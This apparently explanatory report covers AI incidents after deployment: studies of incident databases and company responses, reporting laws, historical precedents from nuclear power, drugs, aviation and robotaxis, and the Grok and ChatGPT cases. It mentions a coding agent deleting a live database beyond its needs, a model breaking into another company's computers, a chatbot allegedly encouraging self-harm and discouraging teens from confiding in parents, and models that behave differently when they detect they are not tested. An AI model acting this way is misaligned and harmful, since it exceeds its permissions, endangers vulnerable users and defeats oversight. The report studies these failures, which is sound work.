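| Company removed a safeguard | A chatbot produces hate speech after an update relaxes its filters | Who approved the update, and why |
| Excessive permissions | A coding agent deletes a live database that it did not need to access | The agent's access settings |
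| Absent monitoring | A customer discovers that a chatbot has been misstating the refund policy | Logs, and whether anyone read them |
| Late escalation | Staff notice a danger, but nobody with authority acts for weeks | Dated internal messages |
| No duty to report | A model breaks into another company's computers, and the law does not require its developer to tell the authorities | The wording of the law |

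One incident can expose several of these weaknesses, but not all of them give developers a reason to slow down. If a test missed a behaviour, developers have reason to hold back other models that passed it, because those models may have the same fault. If a company removed a safeguard, it can restore it and carry on. For example, Stanford HAI reports that Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 followed an update that had relaxed the chatbot's safety filters, and that xAI removed the posts and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. If an agent had too many permissions, the customer can often fix the problem without the developer changing anything.

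Many entries contain little information about the oversight of a particular system. Stanford HAI describes criminals who used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans, mostly older women, that they were in a relationship with him. Such a scam may show that AI tools are too easy to misuse, but news reports seldom identify the tool, let alone a control that should have stopped the scam. Mumtaz and colleagues started with 1,123 incidents that seemed relevant to governance after deployment, and were left with 568, about half, after removing cases of malicious misuse and pure misinformation.

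News reports also rarely contain the evidence in the table's last column, so no one can tell from public sources how many incidents resulted from inadequate testing and how many from, say, excessive permissions.

### What organisations do afterwards

Two studies from 2026 use the databases to examine responses to incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third collection, AIAAIC. It used one news article per entry, generally the first one listed. A language model extracted every action the article described as a response to the incident, then gave each entry up to five of 32 labels, such as "Incident Investigation" or "System & Feature Restrictions". The model found responses in 6,902 entries and labelled 6,893 of them.

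The model's labels seem about as consistent as human ones. Two people labelled 300 entries without seeing the model's choices. On average, the model's labels agreed with each person's more than the two people's labels agreed with each other. But the model and the people saw only the names of the labels, not their definitions, and some results were odd. For example, the model labelled one entry as denial because an executive had answered a protester with "I heard your protest, thank you."

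Mumtaz and colleagues analysed fewer incidents, all from 2020 to 2026, and compared them with duties in the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and European data protection law. They excluded scams, impersonation and copyright disputes, then searched the reports automatically for keywords. They counted words such as "recall", "suspension" and "shutdown" as evidence that someone had withdrawn a system.

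| Response | Popchanovska and colleagues, entries with a labelled response | Mumtaz and colleagues, 480 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Someone restricted, suspended or withdrew the system | 19.5–25.2%, depending on the database | 57.5% |
| Testing or auditing | At most 21–31%, depending on the database | Not measured |
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% | Not measured |
| Denial or defensiveness | 3.3–4.4% | Not measured |

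The estimates for restrictions differ by a factor of more than two, probably in part because the studies chose different incidents. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot but not a scam run by anonymous people. Mumtaz and colleagues also searched all the reports attached to an incident, while Popchanovska and colleagues used one article per incident, which may have appeared before the company had responded. However, a keyword search can produce false matches, such as "recall" referring to a witness's memory or "suspension" to an employee's punishment.

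The lower estimate also leaves out entries in which the model found no response. Including them would reduce the share with a restriction to between 14% and 18% of all entries, although some of those entries did not describe a real incident. Restrictions seem to be common after publicised incidents, but the two studies do not establish whether they follow a fifth of such incidents or half.

Both studies count a restriction whether it lasted a day or became permanent. Popchanovska and colleagues also count announcements without checking whether anyone carried them out. In early 2023, the technology news site CNET told its staff it would stop using AI to write articles, and a month later it was reportedly preparing to start again. The studies don't show whether an incident led a developer to delay its next model or pause training, and they cover all kinds of AI, including older systems that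 have little in common with frontier models.

The evidence on testing is even weaker. The 21–31% figure is only an upper limit, inferred from the numbers for the more common labels. The label also covers any testing or audit that an article mentioned, so a single check of the faulty product counts the same as a lasting change to how a company evaluates its models. Investigations were more common, at 30% to 43% of entries with a labelled response, but an investigation does not necessarily change later tests. Companies rarely publicise changes to their internal testing, so they may have made more changes than news reports show.

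Legal action was more common than restriction, partly because lawsuits and fines are public and make news. Legal action doesn't always put pressure on the developer. Popchanovska and colleagues looked closely at five entries about lawyers who had cited fake cases generated by AI tools. The courts acted against the lawyers, and none of the articles reported a restriction on the tools.

Explicit denial appears to be rare, but silence is harder to measure because journalists seldom report that a company said nothing. The model classified 2,803 entries, or 29%, as having no company response. That share was 5% in the AI Incident Database, 18% in AIAAIC and 35% in the OECD monitor. Company behaviour is unlikely to explain all of this difference. The OECD's automated collection probably includes more articles that do not describe a specific incident, and the model also classified those as having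 no response. A company can deny wrongdoing and restrict its product at the same time. In 2023, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy after the data protection authority intervened, but maintained that it complied with the law.

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring required by the EU AI Act in 77.1% of incidents. Of the incidents serious enough to require a report under the Act, 82.9% showed no evidence of one. These figures don't measure how often companies broke the law, because the duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect and the Act does not cover systems used only outside the EU. A company may also have monitored its system without any journalist mentioning it.

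Mumtaz and colleagues also found that 87.5% of internally detected incidents at least partly met the Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the others. They acknowledge that only 24 incidents were detected internally and that well-run organisations may be better at both monitoring and compliance. A more basic problem is that their test for monitoring partly depended on how an incident was detected, so internally detected incidents were likely to pass almost by definition. The comparison therefore provides little evidence that monitoring improves anything else.

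### Duties to report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of the gaps left by news coverage. California, New York and the EU have passed laws that require it.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |
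| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply the systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Companies that supply the models | Without undue delay | August 2025 |

According to Mengesha and colleagues, no other jurisdiction required or encouraged AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. The vast majority of AI systems in use were therefore outside any such reporting scheme.

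These laws have not yet given the public any usable data. New York's law is not in force. In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which does not have to publish them individually but must send the governor and the legislature an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027. In the EU, reports on high-risk systems will go to national authorities, reports on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, and no one has to combine or publish them. Mengesha and colleagues doubt that current and planned laws will make much more incident data public.

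The American laws also cover few kinds of incident. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered only very severe ones, such as those causing 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version instead uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. That definition is broader, but *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's law, SB 53, did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI chose to disclose it. New York's law uses the same definition, so it would probably not cover a similar break-in either.

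California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in September amid alarm over incidents involving rogue AI, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Broader reporting duties would reveal more incidents, but regulators could calculate how often a system fails only if developers also reported how much people use it.

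## Accidents in other technologies

Generative AI has been in wide use for only about four years, and there is little record of what its developers did after each incident. Older technologies have better records, since governments counted reactors, new drugs and aircraft for decades before and after their worst accidents. Some accidents changed how an industry tests its products, others only reduced how much people used those products, and many did neither.

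### Alarm and habituation

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. It defines a focusing event more strictly than usual, as a sudden, rare event that harms a particular place or community or shows that such harm is possible. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at almost the same time. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) describes how, after such an event, groups that want new rules try to widen the issue while others try to contain it. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, for example, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

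Birkland calls focusing events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, adds that many disasters lead to no serious effort at reform and that a single event is seldom enough. Governments more often act after several similar events, and only during the short time the public is paying attention. Many laws passed after disasters just give more money to existing programmes, so a new law does not prove that anyone learned anything.

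Organizations can instead come to accept a known problem when it repeatedly fails to cause a disaster, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. Engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan expected to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules, but she found in the records that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. Engineers had seen problems with the seals on earlier flights and applied fixes, and because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

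NASA's mistake was partly statistical. If a flaw destroys one flight in 20, there is still a 60% chance of ten safe flights in a row, so ten safe flights are weak evidence that the flaw is tolerable. But each safe flight makes it harder for an engineer to argue for a delay.

The two theories mostly concern different failures. Focusing events usually have victims the public can see, while deviance becomes normal through failures that hurt nobody. An industry can therefore become more confident with each near miss until a similar failure kills people. Even then, it may fix the faulty part but continue to tolerate other warning signs. After the Challenger accident, NASA redesigned the booster joints and resumed flights 32 months later. It then got used to pieces of foam falling off the fuel tank, and in 2003 one of them fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia.

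### Nuclear power

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, was a warning shot in the sense used for AI. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while the instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water, and the reactor core partly melted. About two million people nearby received an average dose of 1 millirem, a sixth of a chest X-ray, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American regulator.)

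The same type of valve had also stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made a similar mistake. That reactor was running at 9% of full power and suffered no serious damage, but the operators at Three Mile Island were never told what had been learned from the incident.

After the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed an outside commission, the Kemeny Commission, which blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as well as the plant. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not put safety first. Once the NRC labelled a problem "generic", meaning it affected several plants, it could license each plant without solving the problem.

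After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, required immediate reports of significant events and demanded better training for operators. Nuclear companies set up their own safety institute within nine months, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*.

The timing of reactor orders and cancellations doesn't support the common belief that the Three Mile Island accident ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. Koomey and Hultman (2011) point out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that new orders had slowed to a trickle before the accident, and that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate in *Three Mile Island* that about 40% of all American cancellations between 1960 and 2010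 came before the accident.

Utilities had good reasons besides the accident to stop ordering plants. Electricity demand grew by 7% a year until the 1973 oil shock, then by about 3%. By 1975, utilities had 35% more capacity than peak demand, though 15 to 20% would have been enough. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which made it very expensive to borrow for plants that took years to build. Koomey and Hultman accept that the accident delayed some plants already under construction and made them more expensive, but they think the other causes together mattered more.

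The Chernobyl accident on 26 April 1986 was far worse, and its effect on construction is harder to dismiss. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful of econometric studies on the subject. The most detailed study to date is a preliminary paper by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, which follows 34 countries that have had nuclear plants. Before Chernobyl, the average democracy added about one reactor a year. Afterwards, the yearly increase per country fell by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors in democracies, depending on the statistical controls, and by at most 0.3 in the other countries.

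These figures count reactors in operation, and a reactor that started up in 1988 was usually ordered in the early 1970s. After Three Mile Island, utilities were still finishing plants ordered before 1974, and the number of American reactors kept rising. Utilities were going to run out of those plants eventually, so an immediate drop after 1986 is partly the result of decisions made a decade earlier. The end of growth after Chernobyl therefore doesn't show that only the second accident mattered. *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, in Scientific American, likewise treats the accident as one factor among several.

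The evidence on politics is stronger. Makarin and colleagues examined about 37,000 votes by members of the US Congress on nuclear bills. After Chernobyl, but not before, the same politician was less likely to vote for nuclear power when receiving more money from fossil fuel companies. Donations may follow a politician's views as well as shape them, so this result does not prove that the money influenced votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power after the accident. *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) is closer to an experiment, because wind and rain determined which parts of Sweden received the most fallout. Voters in those areas were more likely to support the anti-nuclear Green Party, even after allowing for earlier local opinion.

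Countries responded very differently to the Fukushima nuclear accident. After a tsunami disabled the plant on 11 March 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months. In 2012, it replaced its nuclear regulator, which had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The first reactor to pass the new safety rules restarted in August 2015. China suspended approvals of new plants for about a year and a half, then resumed building. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and the last three in April 2023. This was a return to an earlier plan, since Germany had passed a phase-out law in 2002 and extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the accident.

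### Medicines

In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The law did not require toxicity tests, and the company tested the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. Patients drank just under six of the 240 gallons produced, and more than 100 died, many of them children.

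*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining Elixir Sulfanilamide. The FDA could legally seize the drug only because the company had called it an "elixir" rather than a "solution". "Elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it contained none.

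When the deaths occurred, a bill to replace the 1906 drug law was stalled in Congress, though years of argument had settled most of the disputes. Eight months later, it became the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. It required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. This requirement closely matched the failure, since Ballentine notes that a few simple animal tests would have revealed the poison.

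The second reform fits the pattern less closely. The FDA cites an estimate that thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, caused deformities in more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, used the 1938 law to refuse approval. But the company had given the drug to about 1,200 American doctors, and 17 American babies were born with deformities linked to it, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

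Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mainly about drug prices and misleading advertising, but his bill lacked support. After thalidomide became big news in 1962, he reintroduced it with safety provisions that the FDA had drafted, and both houses passed it unanimously in October. According to *Orphans in the Market*, Congress had by then removed most of the provisions on price competition. The new law required companies to prove in controlled trials that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also abolished a rule that let them sell a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

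These laws changed testing, and the second probably also slowed deployment. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies had introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical substances a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. The number had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so comparing the averages alone is misleading. Peltzman therefore modeled drug introductions using sales and spending on doctors. The model predicted a recovery to about 41 a year without the law, so Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

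A model fitted to 15 years of data is limited evidence for that conclusion, but a comparison with Britain points the same way. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)* recounts that Britain also responded to thalidomide, creating a safety committee and a "yellow card" system for reporting side effects. American drug introductions therefore fell well behind those of a country that had added controls of its own.

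### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019 after the same software activated.

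China grounded the aircraft the next day, Europe the day after, and the FAA on 13 March. The American grounding lasted 20 months, during which Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how hard it could push. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator, which Boeing had promised airlines would not be necessary. In December 2020, Congress made manufacturers disclose more about automated flight controls and tightened supervision of the company employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

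Boeing's 737 deliveries fell from 580 in 2018 to 127 in 2019. Air travel still grew that year, and Airbus, Boeing's main rival, delivered a record 863 aircraft. In the terms used for AI, the grounding of the 737 MAX restricted a product but did not slow the industry.

In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it, though nobody died. The FAA briefly grounded similar aircraft and then, more unusually, capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month until October 2025. The cap made Boeing expand production more slowly while it improved its quality control, which is close to the effect people hope AI incidents will have. The FAA could impose the cap because Boeing cannot legally deliver an aircraft without the agency's approval.

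### Cruise and Waymo

The nearest precedent for a race between AI companies is the race between two robotaxi operators in San Francisco. In August 2023, California allowed both Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, to charge for driverless rides at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet, trapped underneath, while trying to pull over.

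Three weeks after a Cruise driverless car dragged a woman, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had not shown officials the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, recalled 950 cars to change their software, and lost its chief executive and about a quarter of its staff. It later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

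Waymo kept expanding, from about 10,000 paid rides a week in the summer of 2023 to more than 250,000 by April 2025. It also had incidents during that time. In February 2024, for example, it recalled its software after two of its cars hit the same badly towed truck within minutes of each other. But it reported the problem and kept its permits.

California's order applied only to Cruise and did not require Waymo to run additional tests. The accident therefore removed one operator, and within two years there were far more driverless rides than before. Much the same happened after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Uber suspended its tests for nine months and sold its self-driving business in 2020, while its competitors continued. An accident that people blame on one company's carelessness can even help its competitors, because they can present themselves as more careful.

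### What led to better testing

Five conditions seem likely to affect whether an accident slows deployment: publicly identifiable victims, a regulator that can stop the product, an investigation independent of the company, an already drafted remedy, and few foreign competitors. The histories support some of these more than others.

| Failure | Could a regulator stop it? | Who investigated? | Was a remedy ready? | Did testing change across the industry? |
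|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-ring damage before 1986 | NASA oversaw itself | NASA and its contractor | Partial fixes | No |
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Only because of the label | FDA and the American Medical Association | Yes, a stalled bill | Yes |
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Yes, by refusing approval | Doctors and several governments | Partly, a bill on prices | Yes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | A presidential commission | Partly, an inspector programme from 1977 | Yes |
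| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Yes | Indonesian, Ethiopian and American officials | No | Yes |
| Cruise, 2023 | Yes | State and federal officials, and a law firm Cruise hired | A software fix | No |

Identifiable victims helped bring about change in 1937, when a mother wrote to President Roosevelt about her daughter's death and asked him to stop such sales. But Three Mile Island changed the nuclear industry without any detectable victims, and the Cruise case shows that identifiable victims are not always enough.

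Accidents can lead to reform even when the regulator lacks the power to stop a product. In 1937, the FDA's weakness was itself the scandal, and Congress corrected it. The power to stop a product matters more in the period before reform. Boeing had to satisfy the FAA before it could sell the aircraft again, so it could not wait for public attention to fade.

Independent investigation looks more important. Inspectors uncovered patient deaths that doctors had concealed, and the Kemeny Commission criticised the regulator more bluntly than the regulator was likely to criticise itself. A company's own inquiry tends to find a faulty part or a bad decision, but the tests that every company must run usually change only if someone asks why they missed the fault.

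Having a bill drafted before an accident mainly helps Congress act sooner. With bills already drafted, Congress acted eight months after the sulfanilamide deaths and about three months after thalidomide became a political issue in the summer of 1962. It took 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash, when nobody had a bill ready. An existing draft also determines which remedy Congress adopts. The law that followed thalidomide was largely about whether drugs work, even though the problem with thalidomide was safety.

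Foreign competition mattered less than it might have, because American rules applied to any company selling in the United States, so Swiss and British drug companies had to run the same trials as American ones. A national rule can bind foreign firms when the market is large and the government can keep their products out.

### The accidents that changed nothing

These cases may be famous because they led to reform, so they may not be typical. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls it a commonplace among scholars that new regulation follows tragedies. Even if all new regulation followed a tragedy, most tragedies might still not lead to regulation.

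Drugs other than sulfanilamide also poisoned people in the 1930s under the same weak law, but those harms had not moved Congress to act. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, listed recent cases when he argued for a new law in 1937. Dinitrophenol had killed and blinded people and was still doing so. Cinchophen, which doctors often recommended, had caused fatal liver damage, and radium and thyroid preparations had poisoned others. These harms accumulated slowly, whereas the sulfanilamide deaths came within a few weeks and had a single obvious cause.

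The same selection bias affects the other histories. People remember Three Mile Island but not Davis-Besse, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after its second crash. The famous cases can show how reform happens, but to estimate how often accidents lead to it, researchers would have to start with all the accidents in an industry, including those that only specialists remember.

It is also unclear whether the accident caused the reform at all. A bill that had been close to passing might have passed a year or two later anyway. In that case, the sulfanilamide deaths made the law pass sooner and probably led to its section on new drugs.

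### When the reaction does more harm

An accident can also provoke a response that costs more than it saves. After Germany closed its reactors, it burned more coal and gas. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They conclude that the closures would seem worthwhile only to someone who greatly exaggerated how likely or how costly a nuclear accident was.

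Japan's nuclear shutdown raised electricity prices, so people used less heating and more of them died in very cold weather. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself. A brief by Neidell and colleagues on that work put the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Their estimate for the shutdown exceeded that toll only when they extrapolated from the places they had studied to the whole country. The abstract of the later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), still includes the finding about cold weather but not the comparison with deaths from the accident.

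Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, though they warn against taking the number literally. It is too high if reactor construction would have slowed anyway, and they could not measure the benefit of avoiding meltdowns by having a smaller industry. They also found that countries that stopped building reactors kept existing ones running past their planned retirement, and that older reactors have more accidents. Halting new AI models would likewise leave people using the current ones. If chatbots are getting better at conversations about suicide, as Mengesha and colleagues estimate, a halt could preserve faults that newer models would have fixed.

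In medicine, slower deployment means that patients get some drugs late or never. Peltzman calculated that the 1962 law was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases, without counting any effect on drug safety. In an article quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the law would have done little to prevent the thalidomide tragedy and has caused deaths for six decades. The 1938 law had already kept thalidomide off the American market, as they say, but the 1962 law also regulated the experimental distribution through which the drug had reached American patients.

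Reforms can also settle on the wrong test. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a 2026 critique, points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the animals laboratories use most. A company could have run the standard animal tests after 1962 and still missed the danger.

Some responses to an accident do more harm than others. Placing inspectors in nuclear plants let the plants keep running, while closing them meant burning more fossil fuel. Regulators face the same choice with robotaxis. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving on similar roads and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo has an interest in the result, but if it is even roughly right, banning all robotaxis after the Cruise accident would have led to more injuries.

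### How generative AI compares

Some AI incidents have identifiable victims, such as people who harmed themselves after long conversations with a chatbot. In many others, the victims don't know that AI was involved, or the victim is a company, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. Slow harms fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that even the Covid-19 pandemic was not a classic focusing event, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place. A gradual decline in what students learn would be even harder to notice than a pandemic.

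Regulators' power to halt a model depends on the jurisdiction and on whether the model's weights are public. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict or recall general-purpose models in the EU. American developers don't need a federal licence to release a model, so no agency can refuse one the way the FAA can refuse to approve an aircraft. In 1937, inspectors recovered almost 98% of the Elixir Sulfanilamide, bottle by bottle. Nobody could recover a model that way once its weights were public.

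Generative AI has no standing body like the ones that investigate plane crashes, and outsiders mostly depend on what developers choose to share about incidents in their laboratories. This is probably the most damaging shortfall, since independent investigation seems to be what led to better tests after accidents in other technologies. It may also be one of the easiest to fix, because investigators need access and expertise more than a settled theory of AI risk.

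Legislators in several places have already drafted bills and rules, so a serious incident could lead to a law quickly. It is less clear what tests the law should require. Massengill's chemist could have tested the elixir by feeding it to a few animals. Developers have no equally simple way to find out whether a model will behave differently when it detects that it is not being tested. A hurried law might require a test that misses the danger, as rat studies would have missed the danger of thalidomide.

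AI differs from these precedents most in its competition. Several companies in the United States and China offer models similar enough for customers to switch between them. If an incident disabled one developer, its customers would probably move to another, as San Francisco's passengers did. A country with a large market could still impose its rules on foreign developers that sell access through their own servers, as the United States did with drugs, but it would have much less influence over models that anyone can download.

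## Failures of AI products in use

Four failures since July 2025 show how companies and governments respond when an AI product goes wrong after release. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and, six months later, sexualised images of real people. ChatGPT allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. An outage at Amazon followed the actions of a coding agent. Thieves used an AI tool belonging to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as part of a $6.3 billion theft. The important details in each case are which control failed, who made the company respond, how long any restriction lasted and whether the company changed its tests.

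### Grok's posts and images

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to users on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks after an update that, according to Stanford HAI, had relaxed its safety filters. xAI said the faulty code had been live for 16 hours and had led Grok to echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. The company deleted the worst posts, suspended Grok's text replies for a few days and removed the code.

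Testing the model before its launch could not have caught this, because xAI had changed Grok's instructions, not the model itself. A company can rewrite such instructions in minutes. xAI already knew the danger from May 2025, when someone edited the instructions and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI then promised that employees could no longer change the instructions without review, and that a team would monitor Grok's replies around the clock. Less than two months later, a harmful update stayed live for 16 hours. Outsiders cannot tell whether nobody reviewed the update or the reviewers missed the problem.

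The posts did not delay xAI's next model. The company launched Grok 4 on 9 July, one day later.

In late December 2025, users found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or with less clothing, and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Apps for making such images had existed for years, so this misuse was easy to foresee, and a tester could have found with a single request that Grok allowed it.

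On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image editing on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Given the timing, the bans probably contributed to this stricter limit, though British and Californian officials also opened investigations that week. Malaysia lifted its block after 12 days and Indonesia after about three weeks.

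On 26 January, the European Commission began its own investigation into whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features to its platform in the EU. Malaysia and Indonesia, by contrast, mainly wanted the images to stop.

EU legislators went further and banned AI "nudification" apps from 2 December 2026. According to The National Law Review, the ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It is part of the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Commission had proposed the amendment in November 2025, before the images appeared, so legislators could add the ban to a bill already under consideration. In 1962, the US Congress similarly added new safety provisions to a bill about drug prices.

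The ban took effect about 11 months after the images appeared, and it applies to every supplier in the EU, including those that had no such incident. But it prohibits only certain kinds of output, so a developer can block that output and release its next model as quickly as before.

### Self-harm and long conversations

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer.

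A typical safety test sends a model one message, or a few, and grades the reply. A long conversation gives the model many more chances to fail. Suppose a chatbot responds badly to one in every 1,000 messages from a distressed user. It would score 99.9% on a test of single messages, but over 500 messages the chance of at least one bad response would be about 39%, assuming the risk stays constant. The chance is higher if safeguards weaken as the conversation continues, as OpenAI said they can. One bad reply can also lead to others, because a chatbot bases each answer on the conversation so far.

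OpenAI changed ChatGPT for young users in stages. In September 2025, it announced a system that would estimate users' ages and apply the under-18 settings whenever it was unsure, according to iPhone in Canada's *ChatGPT Gets Teen Safety Mode with Age Prediction, Parental Controls* (2025). Parents could soon link their accounts to their children's and adjust the settings, Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls* reported. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate version, and the company automatically moves users it estimates are under 18 into it. The teen version limits romantic and sexual conversations and is not supposed to suggest that it is conscious or has feelings for the user, Dawan Africa (2026) reported. These protections depend on OpenAI estimating ages correctly, a limitation that TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New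 Safeguards* (2026) also noted.

In October 2025, OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. It published an estimate of how reliably its newest model behaved in long conversations. This is the clearest improvement in evaluation among the four cases, although OpenAI designed and graded the tests itself.

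OpenAI did not keep all the restrictions for adults. That same month, Sam Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about mental health. He said the company had since reduced the serious problems and could safely relax the limits in most cases.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states filed separate suits on 14 October. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports dozens of private suits and an investigation by 42 states. The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), Arizona also alleges that the chatbot sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding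 in their parents or friends.

The states rely mainly on consumer protection laws, which forbid a company to mislead the public about a dangerous product it sells. The outcome may therefore depend more on what OpenAI told its users than on how well it tested ChatGPT. New Mexico used the same approach against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and won $942 million in penalties and other relief. But a company can reduce its exposure to such claims by promising less, without making its product safer.

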